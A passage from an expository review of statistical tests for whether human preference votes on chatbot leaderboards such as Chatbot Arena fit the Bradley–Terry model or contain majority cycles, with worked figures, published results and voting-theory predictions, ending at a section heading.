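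Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study the smallest departure from the Bradley–Terry model that any test could detect. If every pair among n items is compared k times, that smallest departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Doubling the number of items therefore helps as much as doubling the votes per pair, and a few comparisons per pair can be enough when there are many items. However, this result applies to a departure spread over the whole table of win rates, and a single cycle among three leading chatbots is a tiny part of that table. Their set-up also treats "A against B" and "B against A" as separate pairings, like home and away games, so if evaluators favour the answer on the left, the test can reject Bradley–Terry for that reason alone.

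Singh and Davidov write that after a rejection the preferences are likely, but not necessarily, intransitive. "Likely" seems too strong for chatbot votes, because misfit has many ordinary causes. Their term "cyclical" can also mislead, because they apply it to any triple whose sum is nonzero, even if its majorities fit a ranking.

The strong-transitivity deficit removes one of those causes, a wrongly shaped curve. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, developed it for choices made by language models. They order each triple by the items' average win rates, and call the items i, j and k from highest to lowest. The deficit for the triple is the amount by which i's win rate against k falls short of strong stochastic transitivity, or zero if it does not:

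max( max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ, 0 )

Rates of 60%, 60% and 55% give a deficit of 5 percentage points. The statistic is the average deficit over all triples. It counts shortfalls but not surpluses, so sampling noise biases it upward. If all three true rates are 60%, which just satisfies the condition, samples of 100 votes per pair still give an average deficit of about 4 points.

So this test also needs a bootstrap. Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that relates each pair's win rate to the gap between the two items' average win rates, requiring only that the curve never fall and that it pass through 50% at a gap of zero. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve. A deficit larger than nearly all the simulated ones is evidence that no single score per item explains the win rates, whatever the shape of the curve. One weakness is that the test uses average win rates in place of the true scores,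 based on an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.

Pooling votes from different prompts can create cycles. To check for this, the whole test is repeated within each combination of prompt wording and answer order, with a new curve and new simulations each time. If the excess cycles disappear, pooling probably caused them.

### Starting from disorder

The circular-triad count is the oldest of these tests. Kendall and Babington Smith proposed it in 1940 for data in which someone compares every pair once. The researcher counts the cyclic triples and compares the total with the number expected from coin tosses, which is a quarter of all triples. A total far below that is evidence that the choices follow some order. With 20 items, for instance, even 200 cyclic triples would be strong evidence of an order, because coin tosses would give about 285.

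Later researchers have also used the count to look for violations of score models, but it detects them poorly. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built an inconsistency into two of the 4,060 triples. The count detected this in 8% of simulations, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows. Summing the margins around each triple and counting the sums that differed significantly from zero raised detection to 50%. Their statistic R, which combines all pairs at once, reached 82%. The count does poorly because it ignores the size of each majority, so a result of 6 to 4 counts the same as 10 to 0.

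Luo and Liu's SigRank has the same starting point but allows for missing pairs and unequal weights. Its statistic is the share of the squared results that a set of scores can explain, which is one minus the cyclic share. It is usually calculated from win–loss margins instead of log-odds. To estimate what chance would give, they keep the comparison graph and the size of every margin, then thousands of times choose the direction of each result at random and recalculate the share. When every pair has been compared once, with no ties and equal weights, calculating the share is equivalent to counting circular triads.

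A single triple can never pass the test. Scores explain eight ninths of the squared results for any ranking of three items, and six of the eight possible outcomes are rankings, so random results do equally well 75% of the time. But evidence accumulates over many triples. Luo and Liu join 11 consistent triples at one common item, and random results would make all 11 consistent only 4.2% of the time. In a second version of their five-item example, where all the results agree with one order, scores explain 86% of the squared results, and only 28 of the 65,536 possible sets of directions do as well.

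There may still be cycles among some of the items after a positive result. A negative result may only mean that the sample is too small, so it doesn't establish that cycles exist.

To establish that the majorities fit a ranking, one has to make the opposite claim the null hypothesis. Toyoda does this, so that only strong evidence of transitivity leads to a rejection. For each triple, the researcher works out which majorities would have to change to produce a violation, in either direction, and adds up the evidence for them. A majority with observed rate p and n votes contributes

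2n [ p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ]

which is zero at 50% and grows with the lead. The triple's value is the total for the direction that requires less evidence to be overturned. The test statistic is the smallest value among all triples, and the test rejects at the 5% level if it exceeds 4.23. The thresholds for 10% and 1% are 2.95 and 7.29.

Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of 100 votes. Reversing only the majority for A over C would create a cycle. That majority contributes 4.03, just below 4.23, so the test can't rule out a cycle. With 110 votes per pair and the same percentages, the value is 4.43, which is enough to conclude that the majorities fit a ranking. If each majority is 55%, reaching that conclusion takes about 420 votes per pair.

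If items A and B are almost level and both beat C easily, the majorities fit a ranking whichever of A and B is ahead. But when all three are close to each other, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard, we can't conclude that the majorities fit a ranking.

Toyoda proves that the worst-case rate of false conclusions is the same for three items as for any larger number, because the test requires every triple to pass. In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and between 100 and 900 votes per pair, that rate stayed close to 5% in the worst case, where A is level with B, B is level with C, and C always beats A. When the rates contained a clear cycle of 60% majorities, the test never confirmed a ranking in 2,000 attempts. The test's power, its chance of confirming a real ranking, grew with the number of votes and the size of the leads.

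An earlier procedure by Haddenhorst and colleagues (2021) generally had more power when every lead was 5 points, but less when leads were 15 points and there were many items. It assumes that no pair is nearly tied, and in the worst case just described, its rate of false conclusions rose well above 5% as votes accumulated. This assumption is a serious drawback for leaderboards because chatbots are often nearly tied.

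### What arena data do to the tests

Toyoda's test requires the same number of independent votes on every pair, with no pair missing, and Toyoda leaves other designs to future research. Arenas meet none of these requirements. One could still apply the test to a small group of chatbots that have all been compared with each other by randomly discarding votes until every pair has the same number, but this would remove most of the data.

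Missing pairs affect the other tests less visibly. On a comparison graph without loops, the lack-of-fit statistic is always zero and SigRank's explained share is always 100%, whatever the votes were. The circular-triad count omits any triple with a missing pair, so it misses a cycle of four chatbots if neither pair of opposite chatbots in the cycle was compared. The strong-transitivity deficit uses average win rates, which become unreliable because a chatbot that met mostly weak opponents looks better than it is.

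Singh and Davidov show that when there are many items and at most one comparison per pair, a lack-of-fit test can't separate inconsistency from ordinary noise unless the researcher knows either the amount of noise or which items to suspect. In their simulations, they gave the test the six suspect items, which someone looking for an unknown cycle on a leaderboard would not have. With 200 items, the test detected the inconsistency 42% of the time when half of the pairs had been compared, and 31% of the time when a third had.

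When vote counts are unequal, noise from rarely compared chatbots can hide a cycle among well-compared ones. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items in which a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and most had about two or three. The inconsistent triple was among the well-compared pairs. R detected it 11% of the time when it included every pair, and 68% of the time when it included only pairs with at least ten comparisons, though the scores still came from all the data. The same restriction would be reasonable for Arena votes, as long as the researcher chooses the cutoff before looking at the results. Unequal vote counts also affect the circular-triad count, which gives a pair decided by 3 votes to 2 the same weight as one decided by 3,000 to 2,000.

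Dependence between votes is a bigger problem for most of these tests because it produces false alarms. Votes on the same pair may come from the same user or from similar prompts. Luo and Liu simulated this with 18 equally good items, 54 pairs and nine votes per pair. They compared SigRank with a Bradley–Terry test whose null hypothesis is that all scores are equal. With independent votes, both tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. When votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry test's rate rose to 59%, and at 0.4 it reached 99%, while SigRank's rate stayed near 5%.

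Correlated votes make lopsided results more common. With n votes, a correlation of τ between votes multiplies the variance of the win count by 1 + (n − 1)τ. With 100 votes, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance, so the votes carry only about as much information as 50 independent ones. Every test that treats votes as independent then has too low a threshold, which produces false evidence of misfit in a lack-of-fit test and false evidence of a ranking in Toyoda's test.

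SigRank avoids the problem by keeping the size of each margin and randomising only its direction. This works only if the directions for different pairs are independent, and a user who votes on many pairs can make them dependent too. SigRank was also less sensitive than the Bradley–Terry test in the same simulations. With a moderate real difference between items and independent votes, it detected the difference 52% of the time, compared with 70% for the Bradley–Terry test. At a correlation of 0.4, SigRank's rate fell to 13%. A researcher who knows which votes came from the same user can instead resample whole users in the bootstrap, but the Arena data that Luo and Liu analysed have no user identifiers.

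### Searching through many triples

Testing every triple separately will produce some cycles by chance. If 20 chatbots follow Bradley–Terry exactly, testing all 1,140 cycle sums at the 5% level gives 57 false alarms on average. The standard remedy, dividing the 5% by the number of tests, raises the votes needed per pair more than fourfold. Arena's 427 chatbots would require about 12.9 million tests. Tests that use one statistic for the whole dataset, such as R, the average deficit or SigRank's explained share, avoid this problem but don't identify which chatbots are involved.

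A safer method is to look for cycles in one part of the votes and test them on the rest. A real cycle should reappear with the same three items in the same direction. Singh and Davidov's analysis of American professional basketball shows how much the items identified as part of cycles can change. Their test rejected the score-difference model in each of nine seasons. They then listed the teams involved in cycles, 12 of 30 in the 2023–24 season. A team on one season's list had a 51% chance of being on the next, compared with 39% for a team not on it. Some of this turnover is natural because teams change between seasons. But Singh and Davidov also counted a pair with equal wins as a victory for whichever side would complete a cycle, and teams meet only a few times a season, so many of the cycles may be noise.

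### How close the leading chatbots are

The tests have most difficulty with near-ties, and the top of a leaderboard can be a near-tie even with tens of thousands of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal changes the ranking. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change. This search can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers they report.

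In a public release of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes changed the top chatbot from one version of GPT-4 to another, and removing three changed the top five. In both of the two removed votes, the second-place version had lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. That version had been in more comparisons than any other chatbot, so the change was not due to a shortage of votes on it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also changed the leader in this release by reversing three votes, but with their own search they had to remove five.

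| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human evaluators | 92 | 3,355 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |

MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert evaluators, was the most stable of the chatbot datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and the experts explain this. MT-bench also compares only six chatbots, and larger gaps between them would make it more stable too.

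These numbers describe the worst case, in which someone picks the votes to remove. They show that first and second place were almost level, but they are not evidence of a cycle. The basketball figure is small too, although some teams are clearly better than others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, under which two neighbours must swap places and have confidence intervals that no longer overlap, and this took about 13 times as many changes on average. Readers can already see that such leads are close when a leaderboard reports overlapping intervals. The closeness matters more when looking for cycles, because if a third chatbot were equally close to those two, the three would show a cycle in almost a quarter of samples, even if their true win rates followed a ranking.

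## What human votes on chatbots show

Votes on chatbots depart from the Bradley–Terry model slightly more than independent random votes would. Several collections of votes contain majority cycles, but the specific cycles that researchers have reported either could be sampling noise or were published without the vote counts needed to check them. In each of those collections, one item beats all the others, so the cycles affect only the lower places.

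### A small misfit in 57,477 votes

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* tests the release of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 chatbots, the same release in which Huang and colleagues changed the top-ranked chatbot by removing two votes. The paper drops ties (31% of the votes), then drops every pair of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and keeps the largest connected part of the remaining comparison graph. This leaves 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes.

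The cyclic share of these votes is 4.2%. Noise alone produces an average share of 2.5% in 2,000 datasets simulated with the parametric bootstrap, and fewer than 1% of those datasets reach 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test on the same votes gives almost the same p-value (0.007).

The misfit is small. The paper measures it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Predicting votes from the best-fitting scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote compared with predicting them from each pair's own win rate. Much of that loss would appear even if the model were true, because the 74 separate win rates give 43 more adjustable numbers than the scores do and can fit the noise more closely. After correcting for this, the paper estimates the real loss at about 0.0013 bits per vote.

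Very different patterns could produce a loss of that size. If the misfit is spread evenly over all 74 pairs, the model's predicted win rates are typically wrong by about 2 percentage points. But the loss would be practically the same, 0.0012 bits, if three evenly matched chatbots formed a cycle of 60% majorities, the other 71 pairs fit perfectly, and every pair had the same number of votes.

The votes can't show which pattern is closer to the truth. With about 200 votes per pair, each win rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so a chatbot has to win about 57% of the votes on a pair before its lead is distinguishable from a tie. The analysis also uses only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 chatbots, so the average chatbot is compared with fewer than five of the other 31. A cycle of three can be detected only if all three of its pairs are among the 74.

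The paper does not count majority cycles, and a cyclic share of 4.2% can arise without any. In the earlier example, three 60% majorities fit a ranking, yet the cyclic share was 11%.

The paper also repeats the test with other filters and on separate kinds of prompt.

| Version of the test | Cyclic share | Average from noise | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 votes per pair | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.008 |
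| At least 50 votes per pair | – | – | 0.046 |
| At least 200 votes per pair | – | – | 0.008 |
| Ties counted as half a win each | – | – | 0.06 |
| Coding prompts only | 8.1% | 4.5% | 0.088 |
| Creative prompts only | 4.1% | 2.9% | – |
| Mathematical prompts only | No excess | – | – |

The result holds under different vote thresholds, but it is more sensitive to how ties are counted. Counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls every win rate towards 50%, and p rises to 0.06. If the threshold also includes pairs with few comparisons, the excess is no longer significant. The paper attributes this to ties carrying little information and diluting the other votes. That may be right, but nearly a third of the votes had no winner, and leaving them out strengthens the case for misfit. The choice doesn't affect majority cycles, because adding half a win to each side never changes which chatbot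 is ahead.

The differences between kinds of prompt are still weaker evidence. Coding has the largest excess, as the paper's theory of limited attention predicts, but even that is not significant at the 5% level. The paper calls the ordering suggestive.

Another weakness is that the simulations treat all votes as independent. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 70.6, about 1.6 times its expected value under the model (about 43). With 200 votes per pair, a correlation of only 0.003 between votes on the same pair would inflate the statistic by that much. Some Arena users vote many times, which could produce such a correlation, but Arena picks the chatbots, so one person's votes should mostly fall on different pairs.

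### Four cycles that depend on two votes

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) gave an early report of a majority cycle. They applied methods from election theory to a dataset of about 33,000 conversations with 20 chatbots, which Arena's founders released in July 2023.

One of these methods, iterative maximal lotteries, is based on a game between two players. Each picks a chatbot, and the payoff is the margin of votes between the two picks. If one chatbot beats all the others, the best strategy is to pick it every time. If no chatbot does, the best strategy may be to choose at random among several, with fixed probabilities. The method puts the chatbots that this strategy uses at the top of the ranking, removes them, and solves the game again for the rest.

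GPT-4 came first on its own, followed by Claude v1, Claude Instant v1, Guanaco 33B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, each also on its own. The cycle appeared much lower down, after the method had removed 11 chatbots:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| GPT4All over RWKV | 2 votes |
| RWKV over ChatGLM | 20 votes |
| ChatGLM over GPT4All | 2 votes |

The best strategy picks GPT4All five times in six and each of the other two one time in twelve. Each chatbot's probability is proportional to the vote margin between the other two. GPT4All's is highest because RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20 votes, the largest of the three margins.

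Noise alone could produce this cycle. The most lopsided result with a margin of two votes is 2–0, and when two chatbots are equally good, two votes will both go to the same one half the time. With more votes on the pair, a margin of two is even weaker evidence of a difference. Two of the three majorities are therefore not good evidence that voters prefer one chatbot to the other.

The scores and margins that Lanctot and colleagues publish are enough to count every majority cycle in the release. Their Copeland scores give a chatbot one point for each opponent it beats and half a point for each tie. GPT-4 has the maximum of 19 points, so it is the Condorcet winner. The top five chatbots have 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 points, which is possible only if each beats every chatbot below it.

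Among all 1,140 triples there are four majority cycles. In each of them GPT4All beats some chatbot, that chatbot beats ChatGLM, and ChatGLM beats GPT4All. The chatbot in the middle is RWKV, OpenAssistant-Pythia, Alpaca or FastChat-T5. All four cycles therefore need ChatGLM's two-vote win over GPT4All. If that one result went the other way, a single ranking would agree with every majority in the release. (Two other pairs show a margin of zero, which may mean that they tied or that they never met.)

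GPT4All's position is also uncertain. It beat LLaMA-13B, the chatbot in last place, by one vote, and none of its margins among the bottom nine exceeds 13 votes. It probably took part in few comparisons.

The 20 chatbots produced only four cycles, while deciding the majority for each pair by coin toss would produce about 285. The release is strong evidence that the majorities mostly follow one order, but it can't rule out real cycles among chatbots of nearly equal quality.

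### Cycles without vote counts

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, study how to find the best chatbot cheaply when some charge more per answer than others. Their algorithm looks for a Condorcet winner, so they checked that one exists in seven collections of votes, four from Arena's leaderboards and three from public datasets. Some collections compare image or video generators rather than chatbots.

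| What people voted on | Condorcet winner | Example of a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers, Arena | Llama 4 Maverick | None |
| Answers using web search, Arena | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | None |
| Answers to questions about images, Arena | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash > Gemini 1.5 Pro > Claude 3.7 Sonnet > Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Text answers, early Arena release | GPT-4 | RWKV > ChatGLM > GPT4All > RWKV |
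| Generated images, Arena | Generator A | B > D > C > B |
| Generated images, TIGER-Lab | Playground v2.5 | None |
| Generated videos, TIGER-Lab | Stable Video Diffusion | AnimateDiff > VideoCrafter2 > T2V-Turbo > AnimateDiff |

All seven collections have a Condorcet winner, and four also contain a majority cycle. Gharat and colleagues conclude that violations of transitivity are quite common in real preference data. That conclusion is premature, because they don't test whether noise could explain any of the cycles or say how many votes each pair received. For the three public datasets they required only one comparison per pair, so a "majority" there could be a single vote.

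The cycle in the early Arena release has the same three chatbots, in the same direction, as the one Lanctot and colleagues found. It apparently comes from the same votes, so it adds no new evidence, and the margins of two votes are within noise.

In Arena's votes on generated images, three generators form a majority cycle: B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. The generators are identified only by letter because the leaderboard no longer listed their details. A fourth generator, E, is within about a point of 50% against all three. When four items are equally preferred, 62.5% of samples contain at least one majority cycle, however many votes there are. Confirming a 51% majority takes about 9,600 votes on that pair alone, so this cycle would be hard to establish even with a large dataset.

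The cycle in votes on questions about images is the most interesting of the four because it involves widely used chatbots from two leading developers. It might be real, but checking that requires the number of votes on each of the three pairs.

Gharat and colleagues suggest that text and search votes fit a ranking better because people have clearer criteria for judging those answers. But the text collection has only five chatbots, which form 10 triples, while Arena's image collection has eight generators, which form 56. A cycle is more likely in a larger collection, and also more likely because four of the image generators are nearly equal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether people judge text more consistently than images.

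The evidence for Condorcet winners is somewhat better than the evidence for cycles. Generator A wins at least 60% of the votes against each of its seven rivals. If eight items were evenly matched, one would beat all the others in only about 6% of samples. With five items the figure is 31%, so Llama 4 Maverick's record against four text chatbots is weaker evidence. Gharat and colleagues also left out every item without a published price from the four Arena collections, so a winner there might lose to an item they excluded.

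### Two numbers per chatbot

A statistical model that can represent cycles offers another way to look for them. Bertrand and colleagues, whose work on Elo came up earlier, proposed one that gives each item two numbers, u and v, instead of a single score. It sets

log-odds of i over j = uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

If v is 1 for every item, the log-odds are uᵢ − uⱼ and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. Other values of v can produce a cycle:

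| Item | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0 |
| B | −0.34 | 0.59 |
| C | −0.34 | −0.59 |

With these numbers, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes. On a graph of u against v, the three items surround the origin, and each beats the next one around it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, fitted this model to votes from their own platform and from Chatbot Arena. Inclusion Arena collects votes inside ordinary apps. At intervals during a conversation, the app shows the user two or three answers from unnamed chatbots and asks which is best. By July 2025 the platform had 501,003 usable comparisons from about 46,600 users. They came from two apps, Joyland, where people chat with fictional characters, and T-Box, which offers practical tools. One of the two apps supplied 98% of the comparisons.

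For the fit, Wang and colleagues kept only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons. The values of v for Inclusion Arena were close to 1 and varied little, while those for Chatbot Arena were more spread out. Wang and colleagues infer that their Inclusion Arena data are more transitive and that Chatbot Arena's may contain cycles. They attribute the difference to prompts that come from real use.

A spread in v is weak evidence of cycles, however. As long as every v is positive, the formula can be rewritten as

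log-odds of i over j = vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ/vᵢ − uⱼ/vⱼ)

The item with the higher ratio of u to v then always wins the majority, so the fitted majorities follow a ranking however much v varies. If v does vary in that case, the sizes of the majorities don't fit Bradley–Terry. The fitted model contains a majority cycle only if some of the items surround the origin, as A, B and C do in the example.

The values of v are also not unique. If data fit Bradley–Terry exactly, with v equal to 1 throughout, replacing each v with 1 + u gives log-odds of uᵢ(1 + uⱼ) − (1 + uᵢ)uⱼ, which still equals uᵢ − uⱼ. The predictions are the same, but v now varies as much as u. The spread of v can be meaningfully compared between two datasets only if the fitting method selects among these equivalent solutions in the same way each time.

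The two platforms differ in other ways that could affect the fit. Inclusion Arena pairs chatbots with similar scores, so it has few lopsided results, where a wrongly shaped curve shows up most. It also has different chatbots and many more long conversations. Wang and colleagues compare the two plots by eye and don't test whether the difference exceeds noise. Their comparison doesn't establish a misfit or a majority cycle on either platform.

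### Evidence for a shared order

Luo and Liu looked for a shared order in Arena votes rather than departures from one. They applied SigRank, their test against random directions, to 22,998 comparisons of 20 chatbots in 20 languages. The chatbots are from the same generation as those in the July 2023 release, so the two sets of votes probably overlap.

They ran one test for each language and one for each of four chatbot families, 24 in all. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a shared order in 13 and no significant order in 10. The remaining test had too few results to reach significance. For the four families, they also ran a Bradley–Terry test of whether all the chatbots in the family have equal scores.

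| Family | Chatbots | Bradley–Terry test of equal scores | SigRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 8 | Rejects | Finds a shared order |
| GPT | 2 | Rejects | Finds no significant order |
| Pythia | 2 | Rejects | Finds no significant order |
| Claude | 2 | Does not reject | Has too few results to reach 5% |

Three of the families have only two chatbots, so they can't contain a majority cycle. The SigRank result for them depends on whether different languages favour the same chatbot. In the Pythia family, OpenAssistant-Pythia beat Dolly in 109 of 164 comparisons across nine languages, which is well beyond chance if the votes are independent. But some languages favoured Dolly, and randomly choosing which chatbot each language favoured explained the results at least as well 27% of the time. When Luo and Liu gave each language equal weight, the share that scores explained fell from 76% to 7%.

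Of the four families, only LLaMA could have had a cycle. It has eight chatbots and 2,684 comparisons, which Luo and Liu divided into 169 results, one for each pair of chatbots in each language. A single set of scores explains 80% of the squared, weighted results. With random directions the average was 26%, and none of 199,999 random draws reached 80%. When each language has equal weight, the figure drops to 49%, but the order is still significant.

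This is strong evidence of a shared order among the LLaMA chatbots, but it doesn't rule out cycles. The 20% that the scores don't explain could come from noise, differences between languages, or cycles, and SigRank doesn't separate them. Each result is based on an average of 16 comparisons, so noise could account for much of the 20%.

Even with a shared order, first place can depend on a small fraction of the comparisons. In English, where SigRank also detects an order, Luo and Liu removed 139 of 20,670 comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry leader changed from GPT-4 to Claude Instant v1. GPT-4 had a majority against every rival in the July 2023 release, so the change reflects a small gap in scores rather than a cycle at the top.

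### How often, how large and where

None of these analyses counts majority cycles across Arena's larger vote releases of 2025 and 2026. The only complete count is for the July 2023 release, whose chatbots differed much more in quality than the leaders of a current leaderboard do. A low count in that release is therefore a poor guide to how often cycles occur among close rivals.

| | Misfit with Bradley–Terry | Majority cycles |
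|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Significant in the 57,477-vote release if ties are left out and votes are independent | 4 of 1,140 triples in the July 2023 release, all within noise; at least one in 4 of 7 collections, none tested against noise |
| Size | About 0.0013 bits per vote, equal to errors of about 2 percentage points if spread evenly | Weakest majority of 2 votes for text answers and 51% for generated images; no vote counts for questions about images |
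| Place in the ranking | Unknown | Below first place in all four collections that contain one; near the bottom in the July 2023 release |

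## Cycles among answers to the same prompt: predicted rates and what datasets can show

Arena votes can't show how often majorities cycle over the answers to one prompt, so theorists have derived the rate from assumptions about how people rank answers. The predicted rates are high and approach 100% as the number of answers grows, but they depend on who counts as the majority and how equal the answers are.

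### If every ranking is equally likely

Predictions usually start from an assumption called impartial culture, under which each evaluator independently holds one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so three evaluators can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle has three steps (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and each needs at least two votes, for a total of six. No ranking can support more than two steps, so each evaluator must support exactly two and reject a different one, as in Condorcet's example. Three people can hold those three rankings in six ways, and the cycle can run in either direction, so 12 of the 216 combinations contain a cycle, which is 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

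With more evaluators the rate rises, but not to the 25% that three independent coin tosses give. The majorities here aren't independent, because each evaluator has a consistent ranking. If a random ranking puts A above B, it puts B above C only a third of the time. In the covariances that Liu and colleagues calculate for their proof, this appears as a correlation of −1/3 between any two steps of the cycle. For a very large number of evaluators, the chance of a cycle is then

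1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

The figure depends on what is drawn at random. Liu and colleagues also tried randomly drawing the share of the population that holds each of the six rankings, instead of drawing each person's ranking, and about 6% of those populations had a cycle.

More answers mean more triples, and one cyclic triple rules out scores that agree with every majority. The proof by Liu and colleagues uses only triples that share no answers, such as answers 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. These triples are independent because a random ranking's order among the first three answers gives no information about its order among the next three. With three evaluators, each triple has a 17/18 chance of not being cyclic. There are about n/3 such triples among n answers, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is about (17/18)^(n/3).

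| Answers | Triples with no answer in common | Chance of a cycle, three evaluators | Chance of a cycle, very many evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 4 | At least 20% | At least 31% |
| 30 | 10 | At least 44% | At least 60% |
| 99 | 33 | At least 85% | At least 95% |

The true chances of a cycle are higher, because the argument leaves out nearly all the triples. Thirty answers form 4,060 triples, and with three evaluators about 226 of these should be cyclic on average. The general theorem is that, for any fixed number of evaluators from three up, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as answers are added.

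With four evaluators, a majority is three votes, so a cycle of three answers would need nine supporting votes, but four rankings can supply only eight. Liu and colleagues therefore use groups of four answers, which can form a cycle of four because some pairs outside the cycle tie.

### The top of the order

A Condorcet winner can exist even when other answers form a cycle, as the earlier four-answer example showed. Under impartial culture, this rarely happens when there are many answers. As the number of answers n grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three evaluators, and closer to 1/n with larger panels.

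Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, prove that with a fixed odd number of evaluators, the Smith set almost surely ends up containing every answer as the number of answers grows. A single majority cycle then runs through all the answers, so majorities alone can't exclude even the worst one.

Small Smith sets with more than one member are rarer still. For three evaluators and n answers, the chance that the set has exactly s members falls in proportion to n^(−s/2), for any fixed s of three or more. (A set of two is impossible, because one of the two would beat the other.) Multiplying the number of answers by 100 divides the chance of a single winner by about 10 and the chance of a three-member Smith set by about 1,000. When the Smith set doesn't include every answer, it is usually because one answer beats all the others or loses to all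 of them.

The prediction under impartial culture differs greatly from the votes on chatbots, where all seven collections that Gharat and colleagues checked have a Condorcet winner. Those collections have few items, some clearly better than others, whereas impartial culture assumes that no answer is better than another.

### When some answers are better

Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to answers of unequal quality by giving each answer a positive weight. An evaluator draws an answer for first place with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place in the same way from the remaining answers. When all weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture. As long as all weights stay between two fixed positive limits, a cycle is still almost certain with enough answers.

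The proof again looks at separate triples of answers. If the largest weight is at most twice the smallest, every ranking of three answers has a probability of at least 1/24. With three evaluators, one particular combination of rankings that produces a cycle then has a probability of at least (1/24)³, or 1 in 13,824. This lower bound doesn't shrink as answers are added, so enough triples will eventually include a cycle. It does shrink as evaluators are added, and for 17 evaluators it is about 1 in 3 × 10²³ per triple. The true chance is higher than the bound, but it also falls as the panel grows, as long as the weights differ.

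It falls because the population in this model has no cycles. When an evaluator draws answers this way, the chance that A comes before B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weights as the strengths, so unequal weights give population majorities that fit a ranking. The theorem's cycles occur in the votes of a particular panel, and they arise because a panel of fixed size can't reliably order an ever longer list of nearly equal answers.

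Three evaluators who rank by the strengths used earlier (6, 3 and 2) form a cycle 3.2% of the time, compared with 5.6% for equal strengths. With 101 evaluators ranking by the same unequal strengths, the chance is below one in 100,000. Under impartial culture, where the strengths are equal, adding evaluators instead raises the rate towards 8.8%, because each evaluator is equally likely to prefer either answer in a pair, so extra votes don't favour one over the other.

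Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models fundamentally can't capture human preferences in full. This is right for a developer who wants to respect every majority among three particular evaluators over a hundred answers, since no set of scores is likely to do that. But developers usually treat a panel as a sample of the people who will use the chatbot, and for them most of these cycles are the sampling noise described earlier. The theorem doesn't establish that the users' own majorities form cycles. That requires opposing groups of users whose rankings combine as Condorcet's three do, and only data can show how often this happens.

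### Elections contain far fewer cycles

Political scientists have looked for populations with majority cycles for decades. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed work covering 265 elections and judged the question still unsettled. One difficulty is that most elections record only each voter's first choice, which isn't enough to work out which candidate the majority prefers in every pair.

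Researchers with fuller data found scattered cases of majority cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danes to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Regenwetter and colleagues (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, compared Condorcet's method with two others in four American Psychological Association elections with five candidates each. The methods agreed more than theory had suggested they would.

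Barbaro and Kurella (2025) made a much larger count in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, using surveys of 424,413 respondents taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Each respondent rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point like-dislike scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where two ratings were equal, and then counted the majority on every pair.

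All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru's 2011 election. Its cycle appeared in about a quarter of the samples that Barbaro and Kurella redrew from the same respondents, and in none when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. A few other elections had a cycle below the Condorcet winner. Across all 253 elections, five of 8,099 triples (0.06%) were cyclic, compared with about 710 expected under impartial culture.

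Some of their choices could have affected the number of cycles. For example, they ranked a party last for any respondent who had not rated it. Using the party's median rating instead made no meaningful difference to the number of cycles.

So impartial culture describes voters poorly. The version with unequal weights fits this evidence better, since with more than a thousand respondents per election it would predict almost no cycles unless the parties were nearly tied.

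### Why a little agreement goes a long way

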